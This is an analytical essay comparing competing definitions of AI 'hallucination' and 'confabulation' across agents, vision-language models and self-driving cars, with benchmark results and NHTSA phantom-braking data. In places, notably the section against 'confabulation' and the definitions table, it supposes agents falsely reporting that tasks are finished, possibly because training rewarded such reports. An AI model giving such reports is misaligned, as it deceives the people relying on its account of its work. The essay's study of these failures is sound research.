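Among the models that completed every test, the hallucination rate ranged from 29 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o's was 34 per cent. For most models the rate was highest when the user's goal was impossible, which agrees with *HEAL*. Pop-up advertisements and notifications caused few errors, at most 15 per cent, but the agents received them as text. A picture of a pop-up might be more distracting.

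These rates do not show how often agents hallucinate in normal use, because the researchers selected situations likely to cause hallucination. Small differences between models are also unreliable, because o4-mini agreed with human judges on only 76 per cent of a sample of 160 actions.

### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, studied agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots, and divided their hallucinations into four types of perception error and four of reasoning error. *Perception* hallucinations are errors about the overall state of the screen, or about the existence, properties or position of something on it. *Reasoning* hallucinations include ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, faulty logic and false general knowledge.

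In one example of a perception hallucination, an agent that needed to return to the previous screen tried to click a back arrow in the bottom left corner, where there was none. Another agent was explicitly told to click the first slide in a presentation but tried to open the settings instead, which counts as a reasoning hallucination. Many people would call the second error disobedience or inattention, because the agent did not report anything false about the screen.

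The formal definition in *HalluClear* is broad enough to include both. An action *a* is hallucinated if

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a*\* | *s*) and *Q*(*s*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ.

Here *s* is the information available to the agent, π is the probability it assigns to an action, *a*\* is the best action given that information, and *Q* is the expected result. The definition requires the agent to prefer an action that is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance δ. Nobody can calculate *a*\* for a real phone task, so the judgment of human experts who see only what the agent receives is used instead. The agent is therefore not blamed for facts it could not have known, but the definition does not require it to produce any false content.

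Three judge models estimated how often agents hallucinated on a set of error-prone tasks. Jin and colleagues then trained each agent on about 9,000 examples that required it to describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and check the result. The table gives the hallucination rates before and after this training.

| Agent | Gemini 3 as judge | Seed 1.8 as judge | Qwen3-VL as judge |
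|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58% → 25% | 57% → 25% | 57% → 26% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54% → 21% | 39% → 23% | 42% → 23% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% → 22% | 39% → 22% | 40% → 23% |

All three judges found a large improvement, though their estimates of the original GUI-Owl's rate differed by up to 15 percentage points. Part of the gain came from the required sequence of steps. The same kind of training without that sequence reduced Qwen2.5-VL's rate only to 36 per cent, as judged by Gemini 3. Familiarity may explain some of the rest, because the training examples and the tests of action came from the same collections of phone tasks. But Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at finding items on screen also rose from 23 to 31 per cent in a separate test that used professional software.

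Most of the perception errors made by Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, concerned the positions of items on the screen. UI-TARS, which specialises in operating software, made fewer perception errors but more often ignored instructions. If those profiles are right, the two models need different training. But the judges were not very accurate at sorting errors into the eight types. Gemini 3 chose an acceptable label for 81 per cent of the test cases and Qwen3-VL for 60 per cent. The human annotators had revised some labels after reading the judges' reasoning, which probably raised both figures.

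The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. Most apps have a back arrow, so an agent might try to click one that isn't there, either because it misread the image or because its training made an arrow likely. An arrow would appear in the generated reasoning in both cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some errors belong to both groups, such as typing into a text field that the agent hasn't selected, when both the screenshot and the history show that the field isn't ready. The message to Mike Chen seems to be similar.

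### Driving answers without a picture

Removing the image can show whether a model's answer depends on it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* using DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs. They tested 12 vision-language models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and lost frames, and on completely black images.

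Damaged images made people much less accurate but had little effect on most of the models. The results for black images suggest that this was not because the models were robust. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving and what the car itself would do next. Guessing would give about 33 per cent on the object questions and 25 per cent on the car questions.

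| Model | Object, clean image | Object, black image | Car, clean image | Car, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

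Four of the seven models answered the questions about objects almost as well without an image as with one. The wording helps explain this, because a question may specify the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can guess from these how the object is probably moving. The questions about the car are less informative because most models were close to guessing even with a clean image, so their accuracy could not fall much.

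GPT-4o kept about 95 per cent of its score on open-ended questions about prediction and planning when it was given black images. Advice to keep a safe distance is reasonable on almost any road, so a model can earn marks for it without using the picture. Other models lost nearly all of their scores, and Qwen2-VL 72B's score for prediction fell from 49 to 6 out of 100. That drop could be a good sign if the model was declining to answer, because a scoring system that rewards plausible answers gives an honest refusal a low score.

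Xie and colleagues also tried questions that mentioned the damage, such as a crashed camera. Accuracy usually fell, and some models then answered that they could not determine how the object was moving. So at least some models could respond to the missing evidence, but only when the question mentioned the damage. LLaVA-1.5 could often name the type of bad weather or blur when asked, yet it answered "going ahead" whatever the image contained.

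A crashed camera is a sensor fault that leaves a gap in the sensor record, but the content of the answer comes from the model, which fills that gap. An investigator who looked only at the broken camera would overlook that the system also gave no sign that it lacked an image.

A later driving test, *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about six open-source models. It compared their answers with and without images and checked whether changing the weather in the scene changed their decisions. The models relied heavily on patterns in language, responded weakly to changes in the scene and made confident decisions even without an image.

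More capable models have the same problem outside driving. In *Mirage* (unrelated to *MIRAGE-Bench*), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time without expressing any doubt. These details included specific car number plates. As in DriveBench, mentioning the missing image changed how a model answered. Its accuracy on benchmark questions fell when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, although it had the same information as before.

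Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, a word they reserve for false details within a valid task, such as an extra object in a description of a real photograph. In their "mirage" mode, a model has invented the photograph as well. They also found that a model's reasoning looked the same whether or not it had been given an image. A driving model's explanation may therefore mention a pedestrian's posture or a car's indicator even if the image had no effect on the model's decision.

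*Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by comparing what a model says with and without the image, but it treats the label only as a proxy. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. A model might answer "going ahead" correctly from the picture and give the same answer by guessing when the picture is missing.

Training can teach models to decline to answer when an image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the rate of answering anyway fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent in 10 base models. The models stopped answering from blank images. The remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that were not the ones the question was about, and the models also began to decline some valid images. The paper's examples include medical scans, but a frozen camera would cause much the same problem for a car, because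 an old frame is still a real picture of a road.

### The case for "confabulation"

Clinicians often encounter confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that commonly follows years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe going to work the day before. The patient is not lying, and the account may include real memories from the wrong time. Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, given in answer to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which is unprompted.

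People can also confabulate reasons. In an experiment from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half. His left hand, controlled by the half that had seen the snow, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

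A language model can be in a similar position to the patient who cannot remember yesterday. When a driving model receives a black image and a question about a particular car, the question implies that an answer exists, and the model produces a fluent account that fits the question.

The US standards institute NIST prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination", which it treats as colloquial. Its 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently. It also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier.

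### The case against it

NIST's definition of confabulation does little to separate one failure from another, because it would cover the absent dishwasher, the message to the wrong colleague and the description of a missing image. Calling a failure a confabulation instead of a hallucination does not help an investigator determine whether the model lacked information or had it and contradicted it.

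The clinical definition makes that distinction, but many of the failures described here do not fit it. In *HEAL*, the model had a complete list of the objects in the room, so there was no gap in its information about the room. A model that added a washing machine was contradicting the list. The agent that wrote to Mike Chen also had a description of the screen with Mike's name on it.

Vision-language models can misidentify what is in an image, as a detector can, so Integrative Psych's argument that a language model perceives nothing does not cover them. If a detector's report of a pedestrian who isn't there can be called a hallucination, it would be odd to use a different word for the same error just because the network also generates text.

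The term "confabulation" also compares machines with people. Its definition excludes an intent to deceive, and it is unclear how anyone would check this for a language model. If training rewarded an agent whenever its report persuaded a judge that the task was finished, the agent might report success whether or not it had succeeded. Calling that report a confabulation treats it as an innocent mistake, while calling it a lie implies an intent to deceive. "False report" implies neither, so it is the better term until there is more evidence about intent.

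"Confabulation" seems most useful in a narrower sense, for a false account of something the model has no adequate record of, such as an earlier event or the cause of its own behaviour. "Hallucination" can then keep its narrow sense, though some false claims will fit neither term.

### A robot fetches a cup

Suppose a user asks a robot to fetch a cup from a table. The table is bare, and the camera image shows this clearly, but the robot reports a cup and reaches for it. If the perception network put the cup on the object list, this is a hallucination in the narrow sense. The language model planned the movement from that list and would pass the test in *HEAL*. If the list was correct and the language model added the cup, it would fail the test. The robot would make the same movement in both cases, but the repair would be different.

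Now suppose there is a cup, but the robot misses it when closing its gripper and reports that it has grasped it. The gripper log shows that the fingers closed completely and met no resistance, which could not happen with a cup between them. If that log was in the language model's context, the report contradicts the observation, and *MIRAGE-Bench* would count it as a hallucination if the robot acted on it. If the context contained only the command to close the gripper, the model has filled a gap with the usual result, which is closer to confabulation. The control software might also have wrongly returned the message "grasp successful". The language model would then have accurately repeated a false message, and the fault would lie in the control software.

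Finally, the robot stops halfway across the kitchen because a motor has overheated. When the user asks why, the robot answers that it stopped to let someone pass, but the camera recorded nobody. The answer is false about both the person and the cause of the stop. If the language model never received the motor's temperature, the answer is much like the explanation about the chicken shed.

If someone had walked past at that moment, the camera record would support the first claim, and the explanation would be much harder to doubt. It would still be false, because the robot would have stopped anyway.

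## Which definitions compete, and how do they sort the same failures?

One engineer may call the robot's false explanation a confabulation, while another calls it a hallucination because she uses that word for every false output. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Maleki and colleagues surveyed definitions of hallucination across 14 bibliographic databases in 2024 and found no consistent usage.

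Four definitions matter most for autonomous systems. Researchers wrote one for self-driving cars, one for models that make decisions, one for agents run by language models and one to unify the other three. They differ on whether the cause of an error matters, whether a bad plan counts as a hallucination and which facts a report has to match.

### Any false output, whatever the cause

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) adapts the clinical definition to cars. It defines a hallucination as a failure of machine perception that appears as a perceptual experience with no corresponding external stimulus, but with "the same force and clarity" as a genuine perception.

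Under this definition, false information that reaches the planner counts as a hallucination, whichever component failed. In one example, an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the surround-view software showed a giant fly next to the car. Another example is calibration drift, which makes real objects appear in the wrong place. In the vocabulary the definition borrows from Avizienis and colleagues, a hallucination is always a failure of the perception system, which at least gives the term a fixed place in the chain from fault to error to failure.

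The definition ignores causes so that a tester can alter the information that reaches the planner and see how the car responds, without having to simulate a dirty lens or a badly trained network. This also works for errors whose causes nobody has identified, and Nascimento and colleagues ran their own experiment this way. But the definition doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair. Hansen and Wang, who study world models, by contrast treat identifying the stage that failed as a precondition for fixing it, because later stages pass on and amplify an early error.

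Nascimento and colleagues implement six types of hallucination, but only one, the phantom vehicle, fits the definition of perception without a stimulus. Even that category includes real objects with the wrong label. In two other types, the car perceives a real vehicle at the wrong distance or in the wrong direction, which a clinician would call an illusion. In a fourth, delay, the planner receives a picture that is a fraction of a second out of date. The last two, missed detections and blind regions, reverse the definition because there is a stimulus but no perception.

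One way to fix the scheme is to test each statement instead of each object. If the list puts a vehicle at 40 metres and it is really at 30, nothing at 40 metres corresponds to the entry. This works less well for a missed pedestrian, because the system would have to be described as perceiving an empty lane without a stimulus. Psychologists call failing to perceive something that is present a "negative hallucination", mostly in research on hypnosis, but a definition that requires the stimulus to be absent excludes such cases.

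The paper's abstract describes hallucinations more loosely, as false perceptions that corrupt the car's awareness of its situation. This description covers all six types and is close to the broad sense of the word. It is probably the better guide to what Nascimento and colleagues mean.

### Errors from inside the agent, and from its sensors

In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agents run by language models, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) define agent hallucinations as fictitious or erroneous operations driven by overconfident "human-like behaviors". They say that, unlike other agent errors, these often arise within the agent's own processing, which they call "an endogenous error form".

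Their definition of a perception hallucination is harder to reconcile with an internal origin. It covers any internal observation that differs significantly from the agent's real surroundings, and the first cause they discuss is a malfunctioning sensor, such as a camera with a distorted lens or a motion sensor whose signal drifts. A distorted lens is not part of the agent's processing. The word "often" leaves room for exceptions, but if a broken sensor can cause a hallucination, an internal origin can't distinguish hallucinations from other errors.

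The notation helps explain how this happened. Lin and colleagues write the agent's next observation as

*o*ₜ₊₁ = *Z*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *s* is the true state of the surroundings, *b* is the agent's belief about them and *a* is its last action. The function *Z* goes directly from the world to the agent's interpretation of it, so the sensor record has no symbol of its own. A failing camera and a failing network both show up as an error in *Z*. Splitting the function in two would keep them apart:

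*r*ₜ₊₁ = Sense(*s*ₜ₊₁), *o*ₜ₊₁ = Interpret(*r*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *r* is the sensor record. A sensor fault is an error in the first step, and a hallucination in the narrow sense is an error in the second.

### Does a bad plan count?

Suppose a car correctly locates everything around it but still chooses a poor route. Nascimento and colleagues' definition would not cover this failure, since the car's perception was correct. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025) would call it a hallucination in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*. They study foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Neeloy Chakraborty, the first author, is not the Chakraborty who led the *HEAL* study.

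They found that existing definitions, mostly written for question answering, did not cover the failures that researchers reported in planning and control. Their own definition depends on four properties of a model's output:

- *Compliance*: the output meets hard constraints, for example that an action must be possible for the robot.
- *Desirability*: it does well on softer goals, which the developer expresses as a cost or reward.
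- *Relevancy*: it stays within a set of topics.
- *Plausibility*: its form resembles that of normal outputs.

In logical form, an output is a hallucination if it is

plausible and (non-compliant or undesired or irrelevant).

A car's model looking for petrol stations might list one that has closed, plan a route against the flow of traffic and detect pedestrians who aren't there. A broad definition counts all three as hallucinations, although only the last is an error of perception.

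The developer supplies the constraints, so the definition can fit almost any task. For image captions, the objects in the description must appear in the image. For planning, a plan should maximise the expected return, which makes the definition very broad. If the best route takes 20 minutes and the car picks a plausible one that takes 21, the choice falls short of the desired behaviour and counts as a hallucination unless the developer adds a tolerance, like the δ in *HalluClear*.

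Plausibility is also less demanding than it sounds, because Chakraborty and colleagues use the word to mean similarity of form. A correctly formatted entry for a pedestrian could pass however unlikely the pedestrian is. They are also inconsistent about whether plausibility is required. Their definition makes it a condition, but they later say a hallucination may have one or more of several characteristics, including plausibility. Taken literally, the later version would make every well-formed, correct output a hallucination, so they must have meant plausibility to be a condition.

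Some of the reviewed methods have no list of facts to test compliance against. They instead ask the model the same thing several times and treat contradictory answers as a sign of hallucination. This can catch unstable errors but would miss a stable one, such as a network reporting the same shadow as a pedestrian every time.

Lin and colleagues also count plans as hallucinations if they look plausible but are logically flawed or unsupported, including those that leave out a step or put the steps in the wrong order. They call these "reasoning hallucinations". An example might be a robot's plan to reach for a cup before opening the cupboard door.

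*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's error as a hallucination only if it results from a false belief about the environment. If the agent's beliefs are correct, choosing the wrong action is a planning error, and ignoring its goal is an instruction-following error. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, include ignored instructions among their types of reasoning hallucination.

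The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. A car that drives the wrong way down a street needs a better map or better perception if it had the street's direction wrong, and a better planner if it had the direction right. The route alone doesn't show which, so Liu and colleagues could not classify the wrong-way route in the petrol station example without knowing more. The case for a broader definition is strongest when a single network turns images directly into steering, because the network may not produce a readable description of its surroundings to check.

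### False according to which facts?

Liu and colleagues open their paper, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, with an example. A language model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions would call it correct.

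Their solution is to make everyone specify what they are checking against. They begin with a reference world,

*W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*).

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and logs, and *R* is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are allowed. The reference world can be a document, a database, a simulator or the state of a web page.

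Three more parts connect this world to a particular input *x* and output *y*:

- The view, *V*(*W*, *x*), is the part of the world that is relevant to the input. In their examples, it is the part that the model can observe.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function, *T*(*x*, *c*), uses *W* and *P* to label each claim *c* as true, false or unknown.

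If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the output that a user can observe, then

*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*).

Under this definition, an output is a hallucination if it contains at least one observable claim that is false in the chosen reference world, after the conflict policy has settled any disagreement between sources. In the Holmes case, the answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage and correct if it is the real world.

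An action can also imply a claim. For example, suppose an agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway, its action falsely implies that the button exists.

Under one definition, a model can hallucinate even if it had no access to the facts, for example by naming the wrong winner of a Nobel prize when it had no records to consult. Jin and colleagues use a more lenient definition, which compares an action only with the best one the agent could have taken given the information it had.

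Liu and colleagues would distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and would assess a probability only if the model outputs one precise enough to test. A detector's score of 0.35 for a pedestrian is therefore a different claim from an entry on the car's list of objects. Once the software applies its threshold and passes the entry on, a planner that ignores the score will treat a doubtful detection as a plain claim that a pedestrian is there.

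An unknown claim is not a hallucination under this definition, but other researchers disagree. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, uses the image as the only reference and generally treats new facts that it cannot confirm as hallucinations. Its example is the sentence "This is a beach in Thailand" for a picture of an ordinary tropical beach. The beach might well be in Thailand, but the model would still be claiming more than the image supports.

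A definition that checks answers against two sources needs a policy for when those sources conflict. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defines hallucination as any inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge. If the input is a photograph edited to show a blue banana, a model that calls the banana blue contradicts world knowledge, and one that calls it yellow contradicts the photograph. Read literally, the definition counts both answers as hallucinations. If the photograph took priority, only "yellow" would count as one.

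Liu and colleagues define hallucination in prose and in a formula, and the two can classify the same failure differently. In the prose, they treat hallucination as an error of belief and set aside cases where a model's internal state reflects uncertainty but it answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. The formula depends only on whether the model's claims are false, regardless of its internal state. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate by overstating what it can infer from partial information. If a robot falsely reports that it has finished a task because training rewarded such reports, the formula makes this a hallucination, while the prose suggests an incentive error. The formula is easier to apply because an investigator can check a claim more easily than a belief.

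### A radar ghost checked against two references

Liu and colleagues write about language models and do not discuss radar. Extending their definition to a car means treating each entry on the car's list as a claim and the planner as the user who observes it.

In the radar ghost example, an echo reflected off the metal barrier leads the software to list a second car behind it. The claim *c* is that there is a car at that position.

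If the reference world is the road, *S* contains the possible arrangements of vehicles, the view is the radar echoes, and the conflict policy is that the road takes precedence when the two disagree. There is no car behind the barrier, so *T*(*x*, *c*) is false and the output counts as a hallucination.

If the reference world is the sensor record, *S* contains the possible sets of echoes, and the rules *R* must specify how to interpret an echo. Under the simple rule that a strong echo marks an object at the measured distance and direction, the claim is true, so the list is faithful to the record and the software has not hallucinated.

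A more sophisticated rule gives a third result. Suppose *R* includes the geometry of reflections, and the record also shows the barrier and the real car. An echo at the mirror-image position could then be either a ghost or a real object, so the claim is unknown. Anyone who chooses the sensor record as the reference must therefore also decide how a competent reader would interpret it. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether an image supports a detection.

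The conflict policy can also change how a failure is classified. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests based on the definition, puts language models in simulated grid worlds where a notice-board may contradict what the agent has observed. Its policy is that the agent should trust its own observations, which is reasonable in a simulator that always supplies accurate ones. A car that followed the same policy on the motorway would treat the ghost as a real object.

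A regulator who wants to know whether the car was safe would judge the system's output against the actual road, while an engineer deciding whether to retrain the network would learn more by comparing the output with the sensor record.

### Eight failures under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to eight failures. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that follows from a definition's wording but does not appear in its source.

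| Failure | Nascimento and colleagues | Chakraborty and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar ghost | Yes†: a false object reaches the planner | Depends†: the object is in the data but not on the road | Yes†: the observation does not match the surroundings | Yes† against the road; no† against the radar record, if every strong echo counts as an object |
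| Projected pedestrian | Yes†: a false person reaches the planner | Depends†: the image does contain a figure | Yes†: the observation does not match the surroundings | Yes† against the road; against the image, depends† on whether the figure is visibly flat |
| Insect on the lens | Yes: one of their examples | Depends†: the insect is in the image | Yes†: the observation does not match the surroundings | Yes† against the road, if the car reports an obstacle; no† against the image |
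| Calibration drift | Yes: real objects appear in the wrong place | Depends†: no if ordinary software, not the model, computes the position | Yes: sensor malfunction, including signal drift, is a listed cause | Yes† against the road: the reported position is false |
| Phantom from clean data | Yes: one of their six types | Yes: one of their examples | Yes: poor interpretation of sensor data is a listed cause | Yes† against the road or the sensor record |
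| Missed pedestrian | Yes: one of their six types | Yes†: the omission falls short of the desired behaviour | Yes†: the observation leaves out a real person | Depends†: yes if the output implies that the lane is clear |
| False claim of a finished action | No†: the error is not in perception | Yes†: the report breaks a rule that statements must be true | Yes: an "execution hallucination" | Yes: a claim to have clicked a missing button is one of their examples |
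| Bad plan from true beliefs | No†: perception was correct | Yes: plans must meet constraints and aim for the best result | Yes: a "reasoning hallucination" | No: a planning error |

The phantom from clean data is the only failure that all four definitions clearly count as a hallucination. It is also the standard example of the narrow sense, so calling it a hallucination is unlikely to mislead anyone.

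An investigator with one case of each of the eight failures would count six hallucinations under the definition for cars and all eight under the definition for agents. Liu and colleagues' definition would give six or seven, with the road or room as the reference. Even if it gave six, they would be a different six from those under the definition for cars, which includes the missed pedestrian but not the false report.

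Whether the failures in the first four rows count as hallucinations depends heavily on the reference. Each failure began before the learned model produced its output, or in the numbers that convert the output into positions. The definitions of Nascimento and Lin use the real surroundings as the reference, so these failures count as hallucinations. Chakraborty and colleagues leave the constraints to the developer, who may not have considered the difference between "in the image" and "on the road" when writing them.

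The camera image of the projected pedestrian may be ambiguous. It contains the shape of a person, which supports the report. But GhostBusters could recognise projected road signs from the camera alone, using properties such as surface and depth. If the pedestrian image contains similar evidence that the figure is flat, the report conflicts with the sensor record as well as with what is actually on the road.

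### Missing claims and unfinished actions

The missed pedestrian is hard to classify under Liu and colleagues' formula, which requires a false claim, because an omission might not contain one. They discuss an agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks a "Submit" button that is on the page. If the agent admits that it isn't sure how to finish the task, it fails but does not hallucinate.

A car's list is different because a planner will usually treat a lane with nothing listed in it as free. It seems reasonable to read such a list as a claim that the lane is clear, and driving on implies the same claim. But Liu and colleagues let whoever designs the evaluation decide how to extract claims, so two designers could both follow the definition and count either every missed pedestrian as a hallucination or none.

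Software can mark a blind region as unobserved, so that the list implies nothing about what is there. If it only leaves out the vehicles in that region, as the software of Nascimento and colleagues does, the planner cannot distinguish an unobserved lane from an empty one.

Researchers also disagree about what makes an unfinished action a hallucination. Lin and colleagues require the agent to say that it has completed a step when it has not. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, requires only that the robot keep acting as if it had reached a state that it has not. In one example of this "state hallucination", the robot closes its gripper on empty air, moves the empty gripper to the destination and opens it there.

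By that standard, the robot that missed the cup hallucinated as soon as it closed its gripper on nothing, before it reported anything. Such failures are easy to detect from a recording, but the standard may also count simple clumsiness as hallucination. If the robot aimed a centimetre too far to the left, noticed and tried again, it never had a false belief about holding the cup.

The robot that accurately repeated a false "grasp successful" message from its control software is another hard case. Its report is a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition when checked against the kitchen, but correct when checked against the messages the robot received. An engineer who knew only the first result might retrain the language model, although the fault was in the control software.

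This flexibility is a limitation, because two investigators can apply Liu and colleagues' definition correctly and still disagree about the same event. Liu and colleagues accept this and say that the choices of conflict policy and reference may be subjective, but they argue that evaluations already make such choices without stating them. The radar ghost supports their argument, since the two sides stop disagreeing once each has named its reference.

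### Objections to the word itself

Some critics think a better definition would not help because the word itself is wrong. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, published in August 2025, Tshilidzi Marwala calls the term a "lazy and dangerously misleading metaphor". He argues that it makes a technical flaw sound like a lapse in a human-like mind, distracts from ordinary causes such as poor training data or missing checks, and shifts blame from the developers to the machine.

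Marwala also argues, like Integrative Psych, that an AI does not perceive reality. That argument is weak when applied to a car with sensors.

The objection about blame is stronger for vehicles than for chatbots, especially if "hallucination" is used broadly. If a report says that a car hallucinated, the cause could be a lidar that a garage failed to align, a network that the developer trained badly or a figure that a stranger projected onto the road. Different people are responsible in each case, and readers can't tell which from the word "hallucinated". If reporters had written that the 737 MAX hallucinated a stall, readers might have been slower to ask why its software relied on one sensor.

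The proposed replacements for "hallucination" have problems too. Marwala's suggestions include "data-driven fabrication" and "model confabulation". But some commenters think "fabrication" anthropomorphizes AI just as "hallucination" does, according to a passage from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) quoted by HITRUST, an organisation that publishes security standards. "Confabulation" is also borrowed from clinical language.

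*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more candidate terms. Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage", which moves the illusion from the machine to its user. The term would suit a radar ghost, since a mirage is a real optical effect that a camera can record. It would be confusing for a phantom produced from clean data, and Asadi and colleagues already use "mirage" for a model that describes an image it never received. Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. That definition doesn't fit a list of objects with positions and speeds, because the list isn't speech. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a reply from Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is anthropomorphic too. They defend metaphors in general and consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" better ones than "bullshit".

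*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) keeps "hallucination" as a general term and divides language models' errors into confabulations and semantic illusions. A confabulation persists however the running conditions change, such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed, probably because the model lacks the relevant information. In a semantic illusion, the model errs despite having the information. The test for confabulation would need care in a car, because rerunning the software on the same radar echoes with a different random seed would not remove a ghost either, for reasons unrelated to the model's memory.

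Liu and colleagues reply to the critics that the word is entrenched, that banning it is unrealistic and that researchers can make it precise. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows what "hallucination" means, but a weaker one to Marwala, because most people who read that a car hallucinated will never see a definition with a reference world and a conflict policy. The word may also affect how researchers think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Ibrahim and Cheng, who found that anthropomorphic sentences are becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers and warn that such language may narrow the approaches researchers consider.

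An investigator can easily avoid the word "hallucination" in an incident report by writing that the planner received an entry for a car 30 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, that no car was there, and that the radar had recorded an echo from that position. A reader who doesn't know any of the definitions could then work out that the false car was in the radar data before the software created the entry.

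## How can an investigator tell which failure occurred?

*Phantom braking*, or sudden braking for no visible reason, is a good test case because several different failures can cause it. A vehicle can brake on a road that looks clear to the driver because of a radar ghost, because a network detected a nonexistent object in accurate sensor data, or because the system made a wrong prediction about a real car.

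Like "hallucination", "phantom braking" can name a symptom or a cause. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses it for an unexpected deceleration that the driver did not request. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article for truck drivers, uses it for a vehicle that "sees something that is not there" and brakes hard. To show that phantom braking happened in the second sense, an investigator needs evidence of what was on the car's list of objects, which a driver's complaint can't provide.

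### Evidence from drivers and crash reports

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser. In 2023 she wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the cause of phantom braking was "still a mystery". Cars from many manufacturers braked this way, and she noted that a car could behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle.

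NHTSA opened an investigation of phantom braking in February 2022, covering about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and closed it on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. These reports could describe anything from ordinary braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, to an emergency stop, at about 9.

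NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731, or about 25,900 in total without duplicates. None involved a collision. These counts partly reflect publicity, since NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and news reports. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the investigation and 758 by May 2022, although Tesla had released software updates in February and March to reduce the braking. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have reduced the braking, but some owners may also have stopped reporting a familiar problem.

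In its closing document, NHTSA did not name a cause. It noted that many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road, and that some of Tesla's data were consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but neither establishes the cause. Shadows are common on sunny days, and a driver who wants to explain the braking is likely to notice one. Drivers also reported that their own lane was clear, but there could have been a real vehicle in the next lane that the software predicted would move over. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

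Cummings later took a firmer view of the cause. *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, by Cummings and Bauchwitz, examined California crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars. Land Line reports that there were more than 200 crashes in two years, and that in nearly half of them another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car. About half involved the car detecting a nonexistent object, and 10 per cent involved it failing to detect a real one. In March 2025 NHTSA was also investigating Zoox cars that braked suddenly before rear-end collisions.

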